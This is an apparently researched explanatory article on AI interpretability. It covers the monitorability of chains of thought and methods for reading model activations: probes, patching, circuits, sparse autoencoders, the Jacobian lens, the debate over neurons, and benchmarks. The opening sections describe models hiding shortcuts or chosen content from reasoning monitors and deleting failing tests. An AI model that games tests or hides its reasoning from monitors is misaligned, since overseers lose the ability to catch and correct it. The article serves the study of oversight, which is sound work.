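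OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do better without written reasoning when the network has become better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's design also help. Neither result is good for explanation, because companies want networks that predict text better for every other purpose. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which generally means running activations through the same layers several times before the model outputs a token. Like written steps, the extra passes allow a longer computation, but they produce no text.

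In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The company found this reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to keep something out of it. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

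OpenAI's finding in March may not have applied to other companies' models. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

OpenAI rightly calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may not usually do so, and one that can omit something on request may never do it unprompted. But OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI report behind these results, likewise find that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

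### Monitoring without a complete explanation

Written reasoning can be useful even if it explains the answer poorly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor, often a second LLM, reads the reasoning and raises an alarm if it finds a plan to cheat or cause damage. One revealing sentence may be enough for this, even if the reasoning leaves out some of what caused the output.

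In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this case for models that reason in human language. They accept that monitoring the reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of overseeing AI does, and recommend using it alongside other methods. They also warn that it may be fragile and ask companies to consider how their development decisions affect it. The Google run illustrates both points. By the end of training, a monitor reading the reasoning could still have found most of the shortcuts, but an accidental penalty had been enough to hide many of the others.

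The argument for monitoring is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. If the model has to keep intermediate results in the text, a reader has a good chance of finding them there. The hint experiments provide little evidence about such tasks, since a model can copy a hint in a single step. AI agents work through long tasks with many parts, and even Astra probably can't do most such tasks without writing down intermediate results.

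However, a long task also contains many small decisions. A model may need pages of notes to repair a large program but none to decide to delete a failing test. The need to write therefore makes an elaborate plan harder to hide than a simple bad choice, and simple bad choices may be more common. As Pfau's dots show, a model may also need the space that writing provides without needing the words. Barez and colleagues suggest deleting or rewording individual steps to see whether the answer changes. This is only a partial check, and they note that a reworded step may confuse the model simply because it is unlike the text the model normally produces.

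Monitoring the reasoning can also miss shortcuts. If the reasoning mentions one, someone can check the code to find out whether the model took it, but if it mentions none, the model may have behaved well or may have left the shortcut out. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, a fall in the number of shortcuts flagged would reflect both changes, and nobody could tell from the reasoning alone how much each contributed.

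Reading the reasoning as an argument avoids some of these difficulties. The chain for the triangle proves that the perimeter is 30 cm, and a reader can check the proof whether or not the model followed it. Barez and colleagues describe a similar defence of medical explanations. A model may reach the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then justify it from textbook knowledge, which helps a doctor verify it. This works to the extent that the written steps establish the answer, as they often do in mathematics. A diagnosis usually also depends on how much weight to give each symptom, so there may be a good argument for more than one conclusion. The models in Turpin's experiment, for example, argued for whichever option they had chosen.

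Someone refused a loan needs to know what actually counted against them, which a sound argument for the refusal may not reveal. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication but checking them against other evidence, including the activations the model used to compute its answer.

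## What can be learned from a model's internal activity?

Activations are part of the computation that produces an answer, so a model can't leave them out the way it can leave a hint out of its written reasoning. But they are long lists of numbers, so researchers need ways to connect them to concepts people can name. Researchers use the simplest methods to look for one piece of information at a time, and the most ambitious to try to trace the steps from prompt to answer.

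### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether GPT-2 represents the tense of a sentence, they could run a few thousand sentences through it, label each one as past or present, and save the vector $h$ at the last token after the sixth layer. They then choose a vector of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{past}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

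comes as close as possible to the labels. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. GPT-2's own parameters stay the same, and the probe has only 769 numbers to fit, so most of the work is in the labelling. If the probe is right about new sentences, the vector contains information about tense.

Classifiers of this general kind can be quite accurate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons selected for the task, and that those neurons generally did better than a keyword search.

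A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The token vectors for "walked" and "walks" differ before the first layer processes them, and even a network with random parameters would preserve some of that difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of such random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. A trained model may also compute something and then not use it for the task at hand. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

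### Activation patching

The following two prompts differ in one word. Prompt A is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". Prompt B replaces the second "John" with "Mary", and the likely continuation is "John". Let $m$ be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and suppose it is 3 for prompt A and -3 for prompt B.

Researchers run prompt A and save one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last word. Then they run prompt B, overwrite the same head's output with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If $m$ rises from -3 to 1.5, the effect of the patch is

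$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B} = \frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.75$$

Copying this one activation moved the output three quarters of the way from B's answer to A's. Testing all 144 heads at each of the 14 tokens takes 2,016 runs, which require little compute for GPT-2 but a lot for a model thousands of times larger.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a more selective version, which exchanges one concept within an activation and leaves the rest alone. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task involving short passages, one of them in Spanish. They could read the name of the language from the activations about equally often in all four tasks. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage and, when asked for a famous author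 in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. For these two tasks it must have relied on other information about the language. A probe for "Spanish" would probably have succeeded in all four tasks without revealing this difference between them.

A patch shows what an activation does in one pair of prompts, but the same attention head may do something else in other prompts. A patch with no effect is hard to interpret, because another part of the network may have compensated for the change.

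### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour, along with the connections between them. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a well-known example of a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like prompt A, where the model has to predict who receives the drink. They looked for the heads that most affected the choice between the two names, then worked backwards to the earlier heads those depended on.

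Some heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". Heads at the last word receive this information, and their output steers later heads away from "John". Those later heads attend to "Mary" instead and raise its score. The full circuit included 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers replaced the other heads' output with averages, 87% of the score difference between the two names remained.

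Some of the 26 heads lowered the score of the correct name, and the researchers did not fully explain why. Others were backups that copied the name only after the researchers switched off the heads that normally copy it.

The study required manual work on one type of sentence. A program called ACDC, published in 2023, automates part of that work. ACDC treats the network as a graph of connected components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a contrasting prompt and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The program identifies the parts that matter, but people still have to work out what each one does.

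The GPT-2 study focused on attention heads and did not break the feed-forward blocks into smaller parts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that these blocks are harder to analyze because the features people can interpret are typically combinations of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. A circuit that lists every neuron involved can become too large to read.

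### Why neurons seemed to mix meanings

A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block, after the non-linear function. GPT-2 has 3,072 of them in each layer. Each neuron has a fixed vector of parameters. The block multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the token's vector. If each neuron stood for one concept, a list of the active neurons would explain much of what the block does.

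Early studies suggested that individual neurons are hard to interpret. In one image model, pictures of cats' faces and pictures of car fronts activated the same neuron, which became a well-known example. Researchers also found neurons in language models that respond to many unrelated phrases. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

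The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a network with only two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, comparing the activation with the three directions gives 1, -0.5 and -0.5. A non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero then leaves only the first concept. If the second and third concepts occur together, the comparisons with their directions each give only 0.5, so the method works well only when concepts rarely coincide. The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

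### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions instead of single neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $f$ contains one activation for each feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions, and training usually keeps them at a fixed length. In the loss $L$, the squared error penalizes a poor reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second term penalizes active features, so most features stay at zero for any one token.

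The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the loss gives to the sum of the feature activations relative to the squared error. Suppose the autoencoder can either describe an activation with a squared error of 4 and feature activations that sum to 10, or reduce the error to 1 with feature activations that sum to 60. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 5 and 7, so the first description is better. With $\lambda = 0.01$ they are 4.1 and 1.6, so the second is better. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on a setting they choose.

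Training an autoencoder requires no labels but a great deal of data. One autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. Nobody can describe that many features by hand, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an automated procedure in which an LLM reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The description can be scored by how accurately a second LLM uses it to predict whether the feature will be active in other passages.

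Changing a feature can change a model's behaviour in the way the feature's name suggests. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When it fixed this feature at a high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge.

The features also leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when one of the best autoencoders replaces the activations at a single layer with its reconstruction, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers could make them worse still. Nanda replied that this seemed true but that converting the loss into computing power is quite hard. Later autoencoders may do better, but the missing part of an activation could contain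 the information someone is looking for.

### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes an activation at one layer but not how the network computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation. Like an autoencoder, it has a long list of sparse features, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. In 2025, Anthropic published two papers that used a version of this method to trace how features in earlier layers lead to features in later ones.

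For one prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct paths between them. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The researchers delete weak connections and group similar features by hand.

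In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for "Dallas" activating features for "Texas". The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, raised the score of "Austin". A weaker path went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as a step toward the answer.

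Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Reading a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, it can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which was most of what the GPT-2 study explained.

### The Jacobian lens

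Two other methods examine what a model represents partway through its computation, without tracing the whole process. The simpler one, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the matrix that the model normally applies at the end. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this shows which token the model would produce if every later layer added nothing. The results often make sense in late layers, but earlier layers represent information differently and give mostly uninterpretable words.

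The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, corrects for this difference. They measure how a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would affect the final vector $z_{t'}$ at each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right), \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

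Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to a single prompt and gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, which researchers can apply to any new prompt. $W_U$ is the model's final matrix, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic reports that the lens shows "ERROR" when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and saw 21 rise to the top of the list, then 42 a few layers later, and finally the answer, 49. In another test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

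The researchers repeated this exchange on 50 prompts that require an unspoken step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer for the substituted concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer itself, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the exchange merely inserts the answer because the vector for "ant" already contains a little of "6".

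A related experiment shows how a probe can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10% to 15% of a probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the first part. Most of what the probes detected therefore had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

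The words from the lens accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Information can also be present without appearing in the lens. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked how long the lines were. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

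In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) traced some of the noise to positions in the text that distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the worst clusters. It revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

### Turning activations into sentences

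A list of words can be ambiguous. "Spider" and "eight" might mean that the model is counting legs or that it is about to mention eight spiders. A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one LLM to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. The procedure resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph in place of the list of features:

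$$x \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{x}$$

Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers have no correct descriptions to train on. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately. The training doesn't directly require the text to be true or even readable, but the researchers report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. They have used the method to audit models.

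A good reconstruction is only indirect evidence that a description is correct. If the activation comes from a prompt about tax fraud, describing the prompt may be enough to reconstruct most of the activation, even if the description also makes a false claim about the model's intentions. The two models could also come to rely on details of wording that mean something different to a human reader. The descriptions are easier to read than any other output of these methods, but like written reasoning, they can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers can check a description by using it to make a prediction, or by changing the activation and observing what the model does.

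### The dispute over neurons

Researchers built most of these tools because they had concluded that neurons were unreadable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that view, but in October 2026 he argued that it was largely mistaken. He retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

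Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing in language models to neurons that branch out from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of these cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

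In a technical paper that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model that activates only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons in words. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

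Using a description to predict a neuron's activity is a harder test of the description than using it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random ones. If a neuron responds only to clauses about liability, almost any description that mentions law will still separate contracts from random web pages.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of an autoencoder, and they built a tool that traces circuits from neuron to neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is activated by both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking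 program called John the Ripper, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The 2.9% figure comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open-weight models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for every token to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one token would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here too, since a rise of 2.9% could mean a considerable loss of ability.

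A more basic objection is that the result may depend on the texts used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations. A neuron with one clear meaning in ordinary text might respond differently to gibberish, to patterns the model must learn from the prompt, or to prompts designed to bypass its safety training. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Goodfire could test this by checking its descriptions against such texts. Until someone does, the evidence for readable neurons is weakest for unusual prompts, where safety researchers need it most.

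Some experts who commented before the technical paper came out were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much these combinations matter.

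### Requirements and coverage

All of these methods need access to activations, and most also need the model's weights. A hospital that uses a closed model through a company's ordinary interface can't apply any of them. The other requirements vary, as does the share of the model that each method covers:

| Method | Computing power | Human work | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Very little | Labelled examples | One property at a time |
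| Activation patching | One run per activation tested | Matched pairs of prompts | One difference between two prompts |
| GPT-2 circuit | Many runs of a small model | Working out the role of each head | 87% of the score difference, for one type of sentence |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training on up to billions of tokens | Little, if LLMs name the features | Enough to match a model with under a tenth of the training compute (2024 estimate) |
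| Attribution graph | Training a replacement for the feed-forward blocks | A few hours per prompt | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients on 1,000 prompts | Reading word lists | At most 10% of activation variance |
| Natural language autoencoder | Reinforcement learning with two LLMs | Checking the sentences | No comparable figure |
| Neurons | No extra training, but many agent experiments | Checking the descriptions | Strongest 7.8% of activations keep the loss within 2.9% |

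The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The Jacobian lens covers a small part of the activations, but that part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. The neuron figure shows how few activations the model needs for its predictions, and doesn't measure how well anyone understands them.

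## How do researchers test whether an explanation is right and useful?

A list of important words, a description of a neuron and a written chain of thought are all claims about what caused an output. Researchers rarely know the true explanation, so they have to derive a prediction from the claim and test that. For example, if the word "dull" made a classifier label a review negative, the output should change when researchers remove it.

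Researchers know the true features only in artificial cases they construct themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many known features four leading types of sparse autoencoder would find in synthetic data. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The percentages may differ for real language models, whose true features are unknown.

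### Deleting words

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb acting cannot rescue a dull, overlong film" a probability of 0.92 of being negative. One explanation names "dull" and "overlong" as the most important words, and a rival explanation names "cannot" and "rescue". Researchers can delete each pair and record how far the output falls. They can also keep only the pair and delete everything else, to find out whether those two words are enough to produce the output:

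| Words named | Output without them | Fall | Output with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "overlong" | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "cannot", "rescue" | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Random pairs (average) | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

The explanation that names "dull" and "overlong" does better on both tests. The random pairs provide a comparison, because deleting any two of the eight words is likely to change the output a little.

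Deletion can mislead because it creates text that nobody would write. Without "cannot", the review reads "Superb acting rescue a dull, overlong film". The output for this might be 0.50, a fall of 0.42. Changing "cannot" to "can" instead leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, and the output might be 0.60. Then 0.32 of the fall comes from the change in meaning, and the other 0.10 may only reflect how the classifier handles broken grammar. Keeping only two of the eight words leaves text that is even further from normal. Researchers can retrain the classifier on texts with missing words so that it handles gaps properly, but then they are testing a different classifier.

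Redundant words cause the opposite error. Deleting only "dull" might lower the output just to 0.90, because "overlong" is enough to keep the verdict negative, and deleting only "overlong" could have the same effect. A test that deletes one word at a time would then make both words look unimportant.

Deletion tests also favour some methods over others. LIME and SHAP compute their scores by deleting words and observing the output, so the words they score highest may well do well when researchers delete them again. A high score on these tests shows that the method predicts the effects of deletion, but not that the classifier processes normal sentences in the way the explanation suggests.

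### Changing an internal part

If an explanation names a part of the network, researchers can replace the activations there, as in activation patching, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The replacement activations come from another real prompt, so this method avoids broken sentences. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies this idea to fixed tasks and pairs of prompts, so that different methods are tested in the same way. The tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, and multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

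One part of the benchmark tests circuits. Researchers leave the circuit $C$ alone and replace all activations outside it with those from the contrasting prompt. They then compute

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the score for the right answer minus the score for the contrasting prompt's answer, $N$ is the whole network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part replaced. If $m$ is 3 for the whole network, -3 with everything replaced and 2.4 for the circuit, then $f$ is 0.9.

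A circuit's score $f$ can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that reduce support for the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 that lower the score for "Mary". Such a circuit performs the task better than the full model, so it is a worse description of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure the distance between $f$ and 1 and average it over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so a perfect method would score 0.

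They also trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen in advance. For this model they could check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing should score 0.5 on average.

| Method | GPT-2, names (0 is best) | Llama 3.1 8B, names (0 is best) | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
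|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | Too slow | Too slow | 0.28 |
| Estimating the effect of patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Comparing vectors without any intervention | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The gradient method did far better than random circuits on every task, so circuits of this kind contain information about how the models work. It was less accurate on the harder science questions than on the names task, one of the most studied in the field. The method that only compares vectors did slightly worse than chance on both Llama tasks shown here. Researchers could not have recognized this failure from a score of 0.83 without the random circuits for comparison.

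Patching every connection was the best method for GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they had to use too few examples because the method is so slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Relying on a single test can mislead, since the GPT-2 score alone would have made this method look the most trustworthy.

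### Testing a hypothesis about a step in the computation

The other part of MIB evaluates claims that a model computes some intermediate quantity. One such claim is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the 1. To test it, researchers give the model "17+25=" and replace the activations thought to represent the carry with those from "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right and they have found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

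In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses training examples to look for directions in the activations that behave like the carry. It reached 65% at its best layer. Choosing individual numbers from the activation vector reached 58%, and choosing features from a sparse autoencoder reached 55%. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, no method got above 44%. A low score could mean that the methods missed the relevant activations, or that the model doesn't carry the 1 at all. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Anthropic's study, Claude seemed to add by a different procedure from the one it described.

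Methods did better on the easier set of science questions. The hypothesis there was that the model works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. For the retrieved letter in Gemma, individual numbers from the vector averaged 82% across layers, compared with 70% for autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features were no better than the raw vector. Their result doesn't settle the dispute over neurons, because the numbers they used are not the feed-forward neurons that Cammarata and others consider readable.

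Later entries improved both kinds of score. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition built on MIB, participants found better circuits by combining several methods and discarding connections whose effect was unstable. Methods that allow non-linear relationships did substantially better on intermediate quantities. But Meloux and colleagues cite evidence that a sufficiently flexible method can score well on this kind of test even if the network does not carry out the hypothesized steps, because the method can construct the expected relationship itself.

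### Explanations of random networks

Meloux and colleagues propose checking for this problem by applying an explanation method to a network with random parameters, which can be done with nearly every method. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of how it recognizes sentiment, for example, must be wrong. They cite earlier findings that attribution maps still looked sensible after researchers randomized a model's weights, and that sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. Causal methods such as circuit searches have also produced explanations of random networks, so intervening on a network does not remove the problem.

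Their remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on $B$ random versions of it. If $k$ of the random versions do at least as well as the trained one, the result has a p-value of

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks and $k = 7$, this gives 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that limit if none of them matches the trained one.

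One experiment used probes to predict whether a film review is positive from the average of BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. Yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly initialized versions of BERT, probably because even random layers preserve differences between words such as "superb" and "awful". The experiment shows that beating random guessing was the wrong standard, but not that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since it used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

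In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained token vectors. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and they still explained about 38% after the vectors had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random ones, and the difference was clear towards the end of the network. A researcher who reported only the final probe could have credited the layers with geographic information that was largely present in the token vectors. The two experiments randomized different things, and Meloux and colleagues ask researchers to report what they randomize because it determines what the test can show.

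Meloux and colleagues concede that beating a random network is a low bar. They see a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the name "Mary" without the other. A circuit containing only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score, whichever head it is. The two circuits are the same size, so researchers can't choose between them by preferring the smaller one. Switching off either head in the complete network would leave the answer unchanged, which would show that neither head is the whole explanation. If no such experiment separates the candidates, Meloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of whichever one their program happened to find.

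Meloux and colleagues argue that better methods will not make this statistical work unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as limits on how complex a probe may be, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. They exempt exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses. The exemption is sensible, but it depends on readers knowing whether a study is exploratory.

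### Steering models: AxBench and its critics

A correct explanation may still be less useful than a simpler method, but for a long time few studies compared the two. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by researchers who had made such a comparison, notes that most studies judged sparse autoencoders by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about interpretability research in general.

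*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares about a dozen ways of steering a model, which means making it bring a chosen concept into its answers. The researchers took 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, with two billion and nine billion parameters. They steered the models towards each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another LLM then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, for example, but a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0.

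The researchers also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
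| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with a matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
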